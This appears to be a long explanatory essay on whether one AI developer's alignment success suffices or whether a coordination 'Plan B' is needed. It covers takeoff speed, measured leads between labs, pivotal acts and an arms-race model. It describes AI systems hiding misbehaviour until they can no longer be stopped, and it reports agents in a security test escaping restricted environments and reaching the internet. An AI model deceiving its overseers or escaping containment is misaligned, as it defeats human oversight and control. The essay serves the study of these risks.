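# Is it enough for one developer to get AI right, or is a Plan B for coordination still needed?

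## What is the dispute about?

People who fear that very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about what to prepare for. Some favor the single-developer strategy. They hope that the first company to build such an AI will make it safe while the company still controls it, and that this will spare the world the races, the spread of the technology and the treaties that would otherwise follow. Others would welcome that success but refuse to count on it. They want a Plan B, which means starting work now on the coordination problems that will remain if the strategy fails or only partly succeeds.

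The wording comes from an exchange of comments under *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Racing through a minefield* asks what someone about to build extremely powerful, and possibly dangerous, AI should do. A reader replied that the world seemed to lack the "civilizational adequacy" for much of what the essay proposed: competent global monitoring, a way for AI developers to avoid racing without breaking antitrust law, even common knowledge that there is a problem. Some other rationalists (members of the loose community around the forum LessWrong) were similarly pessimistic, the reader thought, and had concluded that "we had better just get AI right early on", while a single tech company controls it and nobody yet has to face the geopolitics. The reader called this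 "the wrong attitude", arguing that early success would be great but that the other problems still needed thought as a "Plan B" in case things did not go well.

The reader was almost certainly Jackson Wagner. The comment mentions its writer's winning entry in an AI worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, and describes the entry's theme as better institutions that make civilization wise enough to develop AI safely. Wagner had published an entry on the same theme, *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (2022), seven months earlier. He made it with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, and it took second place, according to *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the contest.

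That earlier post already laid out the dispute, labelling the two approaches Plan A and Plan B. Plan A, as Wagner described it, is to invent an aligned superintelligent AI first and then use it for a "pivotal action" that stops rival, unaligned AIs from emerging. (An aligned AI reliably acts as its developer or user intends, without dangerous aims of its own.) Plan B is global coordination, usually to buy time for the technical work. Wagner thought Plan A was decent and attractively simple, but he worried that a pivotal action might work less well if AI improves smoothly and many actors have it at once.

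In the comment, Wagner also asked whether, if poor collective decision-making is the problem, people should build new institutions, such as prediction markets, charter cities and better voting systems. He acknowledged that these ideas might need decades to mature and that advanced AI might arrive sooner. Karnofsky replied that improving institutions was a good goal but not his focus, because the mismatch in timelines was a big problem and because it was very hard to find reforms that would improve all decision-making. He said nobody can predict well how a given reform, such as a new voting system, will work out as circumstances change. He preferred to settle first which specific measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and only then to ask which institutional changes would help the world judge and adopt them. This is why he was interested in AI safety standards and in "nearcasting",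 which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's.

So the two men disagreed about what a Plan B should contain, not really about whether it is worth having. Most of what Karnofsky's essay recommends is already a Plan B. No one in the exchange defended the single-developer strategy. Wagner, who opposed it, described it in one sentence, so the strongest version of it has to come from another source.

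### The minefield

Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Every racer wants to be in front, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine that endangers them all. A company close to building very powerful AI is in this position. If it hurries, it may cause a global catastrophe itself, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful company may get there first and cause one. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, others may still be building dangerous ones, and it has to decide what to do about them. Karnofsky calls this predicament the deployment problem.

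Karnofsky starts from three assumptions. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive this century. He pictures systems that can automate everything humans do to advance science and technology. The second is that such systems might develop goals of their own and defeat humanity, and that preventing this could take significant extra effort. The third is that people may find it hard to tell whether a system is dangerous. If a developer penalises bad behaviour in training, the system may lose the tendency to misbehave, or it may learn to hide that tendency until humans can no longer stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because how people act when they have no power over you is a poor guide to how they will act when they do. A system can therefore be safe enough to sell at a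 profit long before it is safe enough to trust with great power.

He hopes that cautious actors together will always be strong enough to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from doing catastrophic harm. Cautious actors therefore can't simply give up on AI, because they would probably end up weaker than the people they need to contain.

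Karnofsky proposes several kinds of work to keep the balance right. A company could do some of it largely alone: technical alignment research, tests that measure how dangerous a system is and demonstrate the danger to others, and security good enough to keep dangerous information away from careless actors. Other work needs partners. Avoiding a race requires a deal or merger with the rival, and monitoring for dangerous projects worldwide requires governments. Karnofsky also proposes defensive deployment, which means using safe AI to make the world harder for dangerous AI to harm, for example by finding and patching security holes before a hostile system can exploit them. He does not expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce much of this.

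Karnofsky's view seems to have hardened on one point since his 2022 essay, which describes two companies that would both love to go slowly and race only because each fears the other. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who had by then joined the AI developer Anthropic, strongly rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some developers do not want to slow down, and a pact among those who do would not be enough for a Plan B. Somebody would also have to persuade or compel the rest.

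### Monopoly and custody

Wagner's phrase about AI under the control of a single tech company conflates two conditions. A developer has a *monopoly* when nobody else has comparable AI. It has *custody* while its model remains inside the company, even if rivals have equally good ones. Custody ends with deployment, which means putting an AI system to use outside the developer by releasing, selling or handing it over. Theft can also end custody.

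If three companies each hold an unreleased system of about equal power and one of them aligns its own, the other two systems are as dangerous as before. The successful company can offer its method to the others, and they may well take it, but this still requires coordination, which the strategy was supposed to make unnecessary. Somebody has to persuade them to use the method, accept the delay and check that they applied it properly.

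Monopoly without custody is no better. Suppose only one company can build such a system, and it hands out copies. The company cannot recall them if the system later proves misaligned, and even an aligned system will serve many users with conflicting purposes. Selling access over the internet is milder, because the company keeps the model on its own machines and can switch the service off, though it no longer decides alone what the system works on. Theft is the worst case, because it ends both custody and monopoly. An AI's "weights" are the numbers produced by an expensive training process, and whoever has them has nearly everything needed to run a copy cheaply. Karnofsky warns that a thief could be much less cautious than the builder, and that keeping out a state's hackers could take much stronger security than a commercial firm would normally aim for.

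The strategy therefore needs both monopoly and custody for as long as the safety work takes. Monopoly gives the company time to find mistakes, and custody means it can still correct them.

Custody also protects less than the word suggests, because a developer can use its own unreleased AI for work such as AI research, which is called internal deployment. A misaligned system doing AI research is already acting in the world, and it is close to where people are building its successors. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists the distinction between internal and external deployment among the field's generally good concepts, though he acknowledges that none of the concepts he lists is fully crisp. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a model that a few outside testers can query, or one that never leaves the company's servers but has an open connection to the internet.

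### The six premises

"Getting AI right early on" would spare the world the coordination problems only if six things are true.

1. The developer has a long enough lead. A lead is the calendar time between one developer's reaching a capability and the next developer's reaching it. Long enough means long enough for all the work below, so a lead that would delight the sales department may still be too short.

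2. It spends the lead on safety. The same months are worth a great deal in money and power, and the company could use them to sell its product or to build something stronger still.

3. It can align the system and know that it has. These can come apart. A company with a safe system and no way to tell must either sit on it or gamble, and a company that wrongly believes it has succeeded is in the worst position of all.

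4. It can turn that system into lasting protection for others. A well-behaved AI in one data centre does nothing to stop the next company from building a badly behaved one. The developer needs some use of its AI that closes off the danger, whether one pivotal act or a long campaign of defence (Karnofsky has worked through such a case with an imaginary company called Magma), and the protection has to outlast the lead.

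5. Governments and publics accept this, and nobody abuses the power. A company able to protect the whole world from dangerous AI can presumably do other things to the world as well. States may not let it get that far, and alignment with the developer's intentions is only as good as the intentions.

6. The problems that remain are minor, or people can leave them to aligned AI. Even if no AI anywhere has dangerous aims of its own, people and states with obedient AIs can still come into conflict through them.

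The premises depend on one another. If alignment turns out to be quick, a short lead is enough. If the developer cannot tell whether it has succeeded at alignment, almost no lead is long enough, and a government has less reason to accept the company's word. The premises can also partly fail. A company might have an eight-month lead when alignment takes twelve months, or it might protect its own country and no other. A Plan B is mostly for these partial failures, and how much effort it deserves depends partly on how likely each premise is to hold.

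### The strongest case on each side

Pessimism about institutions motivates the single-developer strategy, and the response to covid-19 supports that pessimism. Wagner quotes the essayist Gwern, who points out that respected people had warned of a pandemic for decades, the danger was easy to understand, and cheap countermeasures existed and worked in some places, yet most of the world still responded badly. Gwern thinks a worst-case AI risk would be hard to handle because it would lack all of these advantages. Someone who takes this seriously would rather depend on the good judgment of one organisation than on that of every major government.

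The alignment work is also unavoidable. Wagner grants that humanity has to solve alignment in almost every future that goes well, including the one in his contest entry. There, the superpowers sign "Delhi Accords" in 2040, merge their leading labs and suppress AI research outside the joint project to give researchers time. Progress on alignment is useful with or without a treaty, but a treaty that gives researchers ten more years is of limited use if nobody solves alignment in that time.

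Early success might then make further success easier. Karnofsky's essay describes how safe AI systems could help with each kind of work he recommends, including safety research, security and monitoring dangerous projects. He has suggested elsewhere that a small lead for cautious actors could compound into a large one. On this view, the first aligned AI is the best tool anyone will ever have for solving the coordination problems, and trying to solve them earlier means relying on today's institutions, which are less suited to the job.

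The case for a Plan B starts from the concern that even if one developer builds safe AI, others may not. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that alignment turns out to be relatively easy, so that a safe system takes only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one of the same power. He still finds this situation nerve-wracking, because many different players could try to build systems without making the extra effort.

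Another question is when to start work on a fallback. Monitoring systems and agreements between rivals take a long time to set up, while the single-developer strategy could fail with very little notice, or without anyone noticing, because it may be hard to tell a safe system from one that is hiding something. People who start on a fallback only after the first plan has visibly failed will probably not finish it. Short timelines therefore count against slow projects such as a new voting system, as both Wagner and Karnofsky accepted, and in favour of starting early on measures specific to AI.

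Supporters of a Plan B can also argue that it need not take many resources from the other plan. Wagner saw better governance as a complement to technical research, suited to people with different strengths. Some measures serve both plans. For example, a deal between rivals gives the leader more time, and strong security preserves custody. Opponents reply that money and political attention are limited, and that a badly designed Plan B could do harm, since rules that bind only careful companies could let careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky, who favours standards, calls this a serious risk.

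People can favor the single-developer strategy for different reasons. Pessimists think coordination is hopeless, so preparing for it wastes effort. Optimists think it is unnecessary, because a good enough AI in good enough hands will deal with whatever problems remain. Both groups would work on the same things, but different news would change their minds. An AI arms-control agreement that visibly worked should shake the pessimists' view but might not affect the optimists'. A rival developer catching up within weeks would trouble the optimists much more, while the pessimists might see only another reason to hurry.

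## Why might one developer's success be enough?

The classic case for solving the problem in one place is Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In it, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay stable as it improves itself. This is a stricter standard than alignment with a developer's intentions, because a Friendly AI would be good for humanity in general.

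### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people must go along with them. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. He thought these unworkable, though people keep proposing them. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. He thought this could sometimes work given decades to build a movement, but warned that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

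The sum now looks tiny next to what AI companies spend, but the comparison still seems like the right way to judge strategies, because investors have found the money and governments have not agreed on a worldwide limit on AI development.

A local strategy is only useful, though, if success in one place is enough. Yudkowsky thought this depends on what AIs are able to do to us and to each other, which nobody gets to choose. He described four possible situations:

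| Situation | What a hostile AI could do | What a Friendly AI could do | Who has to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Damage, but not a global catastrophe | Protect people from a few hostile AIs, if most AIs are Friendly | Most developers |
| Easy local | The first AI could not cause a global catastrophe | Fend off any number of hostile AIs, with help from human institutions | Any one developer |
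| Difficult local | The first AI past some threshold could wipe out humanity | The first AI past the threshold could stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | The first developer |
| Unanimous | Destroy humanity despite the Friendly AIs | Not enough to stop people building one AI after another | Every developer, every time |

Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed if its survival depended on every developer getting AI right, because with enough attempts one would eventually fail. He also thought that situation was unlikely.

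The single-developer strategy could rest on either of the local situations, which are very different. In the easy one, a careful developer can arrive late and still save everyone. Yudkowsky's example of how this might happen is that human institutions can reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give revocable power to the Friendly ones. This version therefore relies on the institutions that the strategy was supposed to do without.

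Yudkowsky expected the difficult version. He thought AI would probably make sharp jumps in intelligence, partly because a system might suddenly gain a lot of hardware and partly because it might start improving itself. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement sets off a chain of about 1,700 (1 divided by 0.0006) and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the chain can keep growing until something else stops it. A tiny change in the AI's ability could therefore determine whether self-improvement dies out or keeps growing.

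Yudkowsky wasn't certain that a sharp jump would come, so he also argued that preparing for one is safer. A plan designed for slow growth fails catastrophically if the first AI decides everything. If no jump comes, people who prepared for one can switch to making most AIs Friendly, and their technical work will still be useful. This is a good argument for doing the technical work early, but a weaker one for postponing the political work, because by Yudkowsky's own account majoritarian strategies take decades.

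### From first to the only one that matters

Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, developed the idea further in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in power large enough to let one actor dominate the world. An actor that uses this advantage to suppress its competitors could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

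The first step towards a singleton is for a small lead in time to become a large lead in capability. Suppose two developers are on the same path, three months apart. If their systems' capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's, but if it doubles every week, the leader's is about 8,000 times as capable. Capability doesn't really come in units like this, but the example shows why the argument depends so much on the speed of AI progress, or "takeoff". Bostrom thought that if takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. He thought that if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and that at speeds in between, either could happen.

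Even a lead of a few hours might be enough if the leader reaches the right technology first. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI works out protein folding three days before its rival and molecular nanotechnology six hours before. It can then use those six hours to disable the rival's research.

The leader must also be able and willing to use its capability to control others. Being better at research does not automatically let anyone stop a laboratory in another country, and those who could might choose not to. Bostrom notes that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world, but he thought an AI pursuing its own goals might be less hesitant. In the single-developer strategy, however, the AI is supposed to do what people want, so people make the decision and the nuclear precedent is still relevant.

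Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a world government as well as a company or an AI. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* uses the word for global governance that would strengthen cooperation between states, much as states reduce violence among their own citizens. A treaty with strong enough enforcement could therefore create a singleton, so people who agree that the world needs one can still disagree about whether a single developer should create it.

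### Four reasons to rely on one developer

The simplest reason is that fewer developers have to cooperate. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of following a safety rule. The chance that all ten follow it is about 35%, but if only one developer matters, the chance is 90%. The other nine don't matter if takeoff is fast and confined to one project, so that the first AI can stop the rest, or if defence is so easy that one good AI can protect everyone whenever it arrives. In a gradual takeoff without easy defence, the other nine still have to cooperate.

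A second reason is that a developer can still test, retrain or shut off an AI in its custody. A fast takeoff undermines this reason, because the developer may have no time to find mistakes before the system is too powerful to correct. Somebody would then have to get Friendly AI right on the first try. This reason is therefore in tension with the first, which relies on a fast takeoff to make one developer's success decisive.

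Yudkowsky never put much faith in testing. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of his 2013 discussion with Karnofsky and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky objected that trying something 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world is not like drawing 10,001 times from the same barrel, because a superintelligent system would face circumstances that its tests never covered. Steinhardt was less convinced that developers have to build safety in from the start. He thought that more technical safety research would let them add it later in the process. If he is right, the time a developer has a system in custody is much more useful.

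A third reason is that existing institutions look too weak to manage deployment. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that AI's benefits, and the competitive advantage it gives, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, so their institute concentrated on Friendly AI. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem and he didn't expect that to change, so the mission was "just go do it". Weak institutions are a problem at any speed of takeoff, though a fast takeoff gives them less time to improve.

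Part of this pessimism came from Yudkowsky's belief in 2008 that AI would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because its raw materials were already everywhere, even in watches and dishwashers, and only knowledge was missing. Frontier AI turned out to need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count. Yudkowsky has since changed his strategy, and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he called for an international ban that would put those chips in a limited number of supervised data centres. Even in 2010, he and his co-authors wanted research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race.

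Pessimism about institutions should also extend to companies. In 2013, Yudkowsky had little hope that giving safety results to a random AI project about to destroy the world would make its AI safe. He thought a safe project would need to have been far more concerned from the start than anyone he saw in the field. His local strategy relied on an unusually careful team, whereas the modern single-developer strategy usually relies on a company with customers and competitors.

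The last reason is that an aligned AI could do the later work itself. Yudkowsky suggested that if humanity wins the first round against smarter-than-human intelligence, it can call on such intelligence in later rounds. This was why he wanted Friendly AI to come before advanced nanotechnology. He thought Friendly AI would help people handle the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would provide enormous computers, which would make it easier to build AI by brute force but no easier to make it Friendly. The argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, but the help has to arrive before the problems get out of hand. If takeoff is gradual, rivals will have capable AIs helping them too. Whether AI could solve coordination problems, as opposed to technical ones, is a separate question.

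### Hanson's objection

In a series of 2008 blog posts that MIRI later published as a book, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent several years as an AI researcher, thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double in size every few months or even weeks. But he doubted that the growth would be concentrated in one place.

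Hanson mainly argued that innovators depend on one another, because most progress comes from many small improvements and a project gets most of its tools and ideas from outside. In his post "Shared AI Wins", he argued that AI developers who use common standards can benefit from everyone else's improvements, so they should outpace a developer who works alone. He also noted that farming and industry both made economies grow much faster, but the methods spread, and no small group used them to take over the world.

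Yudkowsky replied that these precedents leave out the most important change. Farmers and industrialists had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence and immediately use the gain to improve itself again. The gains could build up inside one system much faster than they spread to others. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily share what they had learned. AI researchers at the time could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program, so he saw little reason to expect much trade in it. His favourite precedent was human evolution. Chimpanzees are very close relatives of humans, but humans developed technology slightly earlier and ended up with all of it.

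In a 2014 post quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hanson said that after reading *Superintelligence* he still found it hard to accept a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks.

Hanson looks closer to the truth about how AI has developed so far. Rival companies use similar designs and learn from one another's published work, and their systems have improved over years rather than overnight. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because human researchers did most of that work, and his feedback loop would only become strong once AIs do most of it. The leading companies also have far more than a tiny fraction of the world's AI resources, so one of them would not need to start with almost nothing, as in the scenario Hanson found so implausible. Hanson's point about sharing still applies to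 them, and people can measure how long their leads last.

"Fast takeoff" can also mean either that capabilities grow quickly overall or that one developer pulls far ahead. If AI makes everyone's capabilities double every month, takeoff is fast, but the first developer may still have many close competitors. One developer's success is decisive only if its capabilities grow faster than its methods spread to others.

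### What the case takes for granted

Even if one project pulls ahead, the argument depends on a good AI being able to protect everyone else. One of the two assumptions that define Yudkowsky's difficult local situation is that the first AI, if Friendly, can stop hostile AIs or find "some other creative way" to keep humanity safe, but he didn't show that such a way exists. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage would provide the power for a pivotal act, but not a safe way to carry one out.

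The case also depends on the first developer being careful. Yudkowsky worried that growing computing power would make it easier to build AI without understanding it, but wouldn't help make it Friendly. This gives careless developers an advantage in a race. If one of them wins, the failure is permanent because of the same first-mover effect that could have made one success enough.

The winner must also be someone we can trust with enormous power. In *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, a LessWrong contributor argued that people in control of a powerful AI might use it selfishly while persuading themselves they were helping humanity. Good intentions beforehand would be little reassurance, because people can change once they can get away with more. The contributor expected the first mover to be a project backed by a rich organisation such as Google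 or the US Department of Defense, not a small institute devoted to Friendly AI.

Finally, the rest of the world has to let the developer finish. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns of "first-strike instability": if one AI might soon take over the world, those with something to lose have a reason to oppose it, possibly by attacking first. The danger begins when a takeover looks plausible, which could be well before the AI can protect anybody. The developer would then have to convince rival states that it is not a threat, without help from the AI that was supposed to make such diplomacy unnecessary.

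## Would one developer have a long enough lead, and would it use it?

The leads measured so far are short. Since 2024, the leading companies have usually been weeks apart, and the best downloadable models have trailed them by several months. A company that wants to make its AI safe before anyone else has something comparable would therefore have little time, unless AI itself changes the pace of research. It would also have to spend that time on safety while its competitors caught up.

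### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it published a history of which models had held the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

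These figures measure how long each model led, so a company can end its own lead by releasing a higher-scoring model. OpenAI's o1-mini took the top spot in September 2024, and o1 replaced it 96 days later and stayed for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change at the top, and it acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. For both reasons, seven weeks probably understates how long a company stays in front.

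But a rival can catch up with the leader without taking the top spot. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 47 days earlier. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the index can't show which model was better. Other rankings look similar. Artificial Analysis (2026), which keeps some of its test material private so that companies can't train for it, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first in September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second.

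A composite score might hide a lead in one dangerous skill, so it is worth looking at a single hard task as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and it became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported the following month in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

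The interval was 16 days, which is only a rough guide to Anthropic's real lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partner organisations were already using Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs when Anthropic announced it, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second, harder simulation that no model had beaten before. Anthropic was still ahead on that simulation, but the two companies' models were about equal on a range of other cyber benchmarks, as sceptics pointed out in June, according to Epoch AI.

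All these comparisons use the dates when companies released or announced their models, but the single-developer strategy depends on the models they have internally. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, so it had a newer model than the one its customers could use. The true lead could be longer than the public one, or it could be shorter or even reversed if the apparent follower is holding back more than the leader. A developer deciding whether it has time to slow down can't be sure of its lead either, because it can't see its rivals' unreleased systems.

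### Followers that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run the models, change them and remove their safeguards. The lag between these models and the best closed ones shows roughly how long only a few companies have a dangerous capability.

Epoch AI estimated this lag in May 2026. For each day since 1 January, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher rather than statistically tie. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months since the start of 2023, so the gap has grown slightly, if at all. Epoch thinks the real gap may be larger, partly because the makers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks.

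Open-weight models lag the frontier by a similar amount in cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks, it got only as far as a model from November 2025, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

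AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A newer estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October, put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but it gives no sign that the gap is about to close.

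Even a few months' lead can mean a large difference in ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the models of a developer 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks about two to three times as long.

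A follower can still be dangerous. Epoch also reported in October that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The lag measures how long a careful company has before others reach its level, but they might be able to do serious harm well below that level.

All these figures may be imprecise. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, Epoch's index has shown a gap of roughly 3 to 7 months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But the newsletter points out that both Epoch and CAISI test models in simple, standardised set-ups, without the more elaborate coding tools that companies train their models to use. Results might differ with those tools. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for the true lead to be several years rather than a few months.

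### Theft and imitation

A follower can catch up faster by copying, for example through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch's Anson Ho asked in April 2026 whether Chinese and open-model companies could keep up with the frontier through distillation and by attracting talent. Measured leads already include the effect of current copying, so subtracting it again would count it twice. But if copying became easier, future leads would be shorter than past ones.

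A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its model internal, because rivals then have no outputs to train on. This supports the single-developer strategy, but the company also gives up the revenue from selling access, which pays for the chips and staff that put it ahead. Keeping the model internal also doesn't stop researchers from taking ideas to a new employer.

Anyone who steals the leading developer's model weights catches up at once, but still lacks the methods, staff and chips needed to build the next model. The leader may therefore pull ahead again if it keeps advancing, but not if it has stopped to work on safety, so theft does the most damage to a company that is using its lead as the strategy intends. If the stolen model can do AI research, it can also do much of the work of the research staff the thief lacks.

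It isn't clear that companies can prevent this. In November 2026, Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI had tested its own defences that autumn by having AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The test didn't cover spies breaking in, but a spy already inside might have been able to use some of the same flaws.

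### If AI does the research

Supporters of the single-developer strategy can reply that past leads are a poor guide to future ones, because the first company to automate AI research will suddenly move much faster than the others. This is a modern version of Yudkowsky's feedback loop.

Suppose the leader builds an AI that makes its research ten times as fast, and the follower is three months behind. The follower continues at the old pace until it builds a similar AI. The table shows each company's progress past the point where research speeds up, measured in months at the old pace.

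| Calendar month | Leader, if it keeps going | Leader, if it stops at month 3 | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

When the follower reaches the speed-up at month 3, the leader is 30 months of old-pace progress ahead, which could make it far more powerful. But the leader can pause for only three calendar months before the follower catches up, the same as before the speed-up, because the follower's research is now ten times as fast too.

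Even if the speed-up keeps growing, the calendar lead stays at three months as long as the follower goes through the same stages at the same pace. The lead grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did. This could happen if the leader bought up scarce chips, stopped publishing its methods or used its AI to hold the follower back. The follower could also move faster than the leader did, by stealing the system or by knowing which approach had worked.

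Faster research also means that a developer gives up more progress in AI power for each month it spends on safety. Suppose the leader spends the first two months on safety and the third on making its AI more powerful. When the follower reaches the speed-up, the leader is ahead by 10 months of progress at the old pace instead of 30. It has given up two-thirds of its advantage in power, which it might have needed to protect others.

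The best reply is that the company could automate safety research as well, though it would have to trust the AI that does the work. A safety programme that would take people 12 months would take about five weeks at ten times the speed, well within a three-month lead. But some of the work may be impossible to speed up, because people have to check results or because an experiment takes a fixed amount of time. If a quarter of the programme can't be sped up, that part alone takes three months and the rest takes nearly another month, so the company misses its deadline.

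The most striking evidence that the acceleration has begun comes from Anthropic's own figures. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If 26% of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude may also speed up work that people lead, or smaller, since supervising Claude takes time.

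Epoch's index doesn't show a tenfold acceleration either. The top score rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or roughly 10 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose at 13 to 16 points a year, depending on the edition of the index. Progress has become faster, but the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 could explain much of the speedup without any contribution from automated research. An index built from benchmarks might also miss gains in research itself, or show them only after a delay.

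Progress in cyber skills has accelerated more sharply. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or an isolated jump. Two rival companies made the jump at almost the same time, so it is weak evidence that faster progress will extend the leader's lead.

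AI is evidently doing a growing part of AI research, but there is no public sign yet that this is helping any one company pull ahead of the others. That could change quickly, and a company that began to pull ahead might not announce it.

### The incentive to hurry

A long lead doesn't help anyone else if the developer uses it to get further ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI.

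In their model, each team gets a random level of capability and then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. An unsafe AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

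Suppose the two best teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin *d*. If the leader takes a level of care *s*, the follower can overtake it by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*, and would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, so the follower does better by cutting corners whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore can't take more care than *d*/*e* without losing the race.

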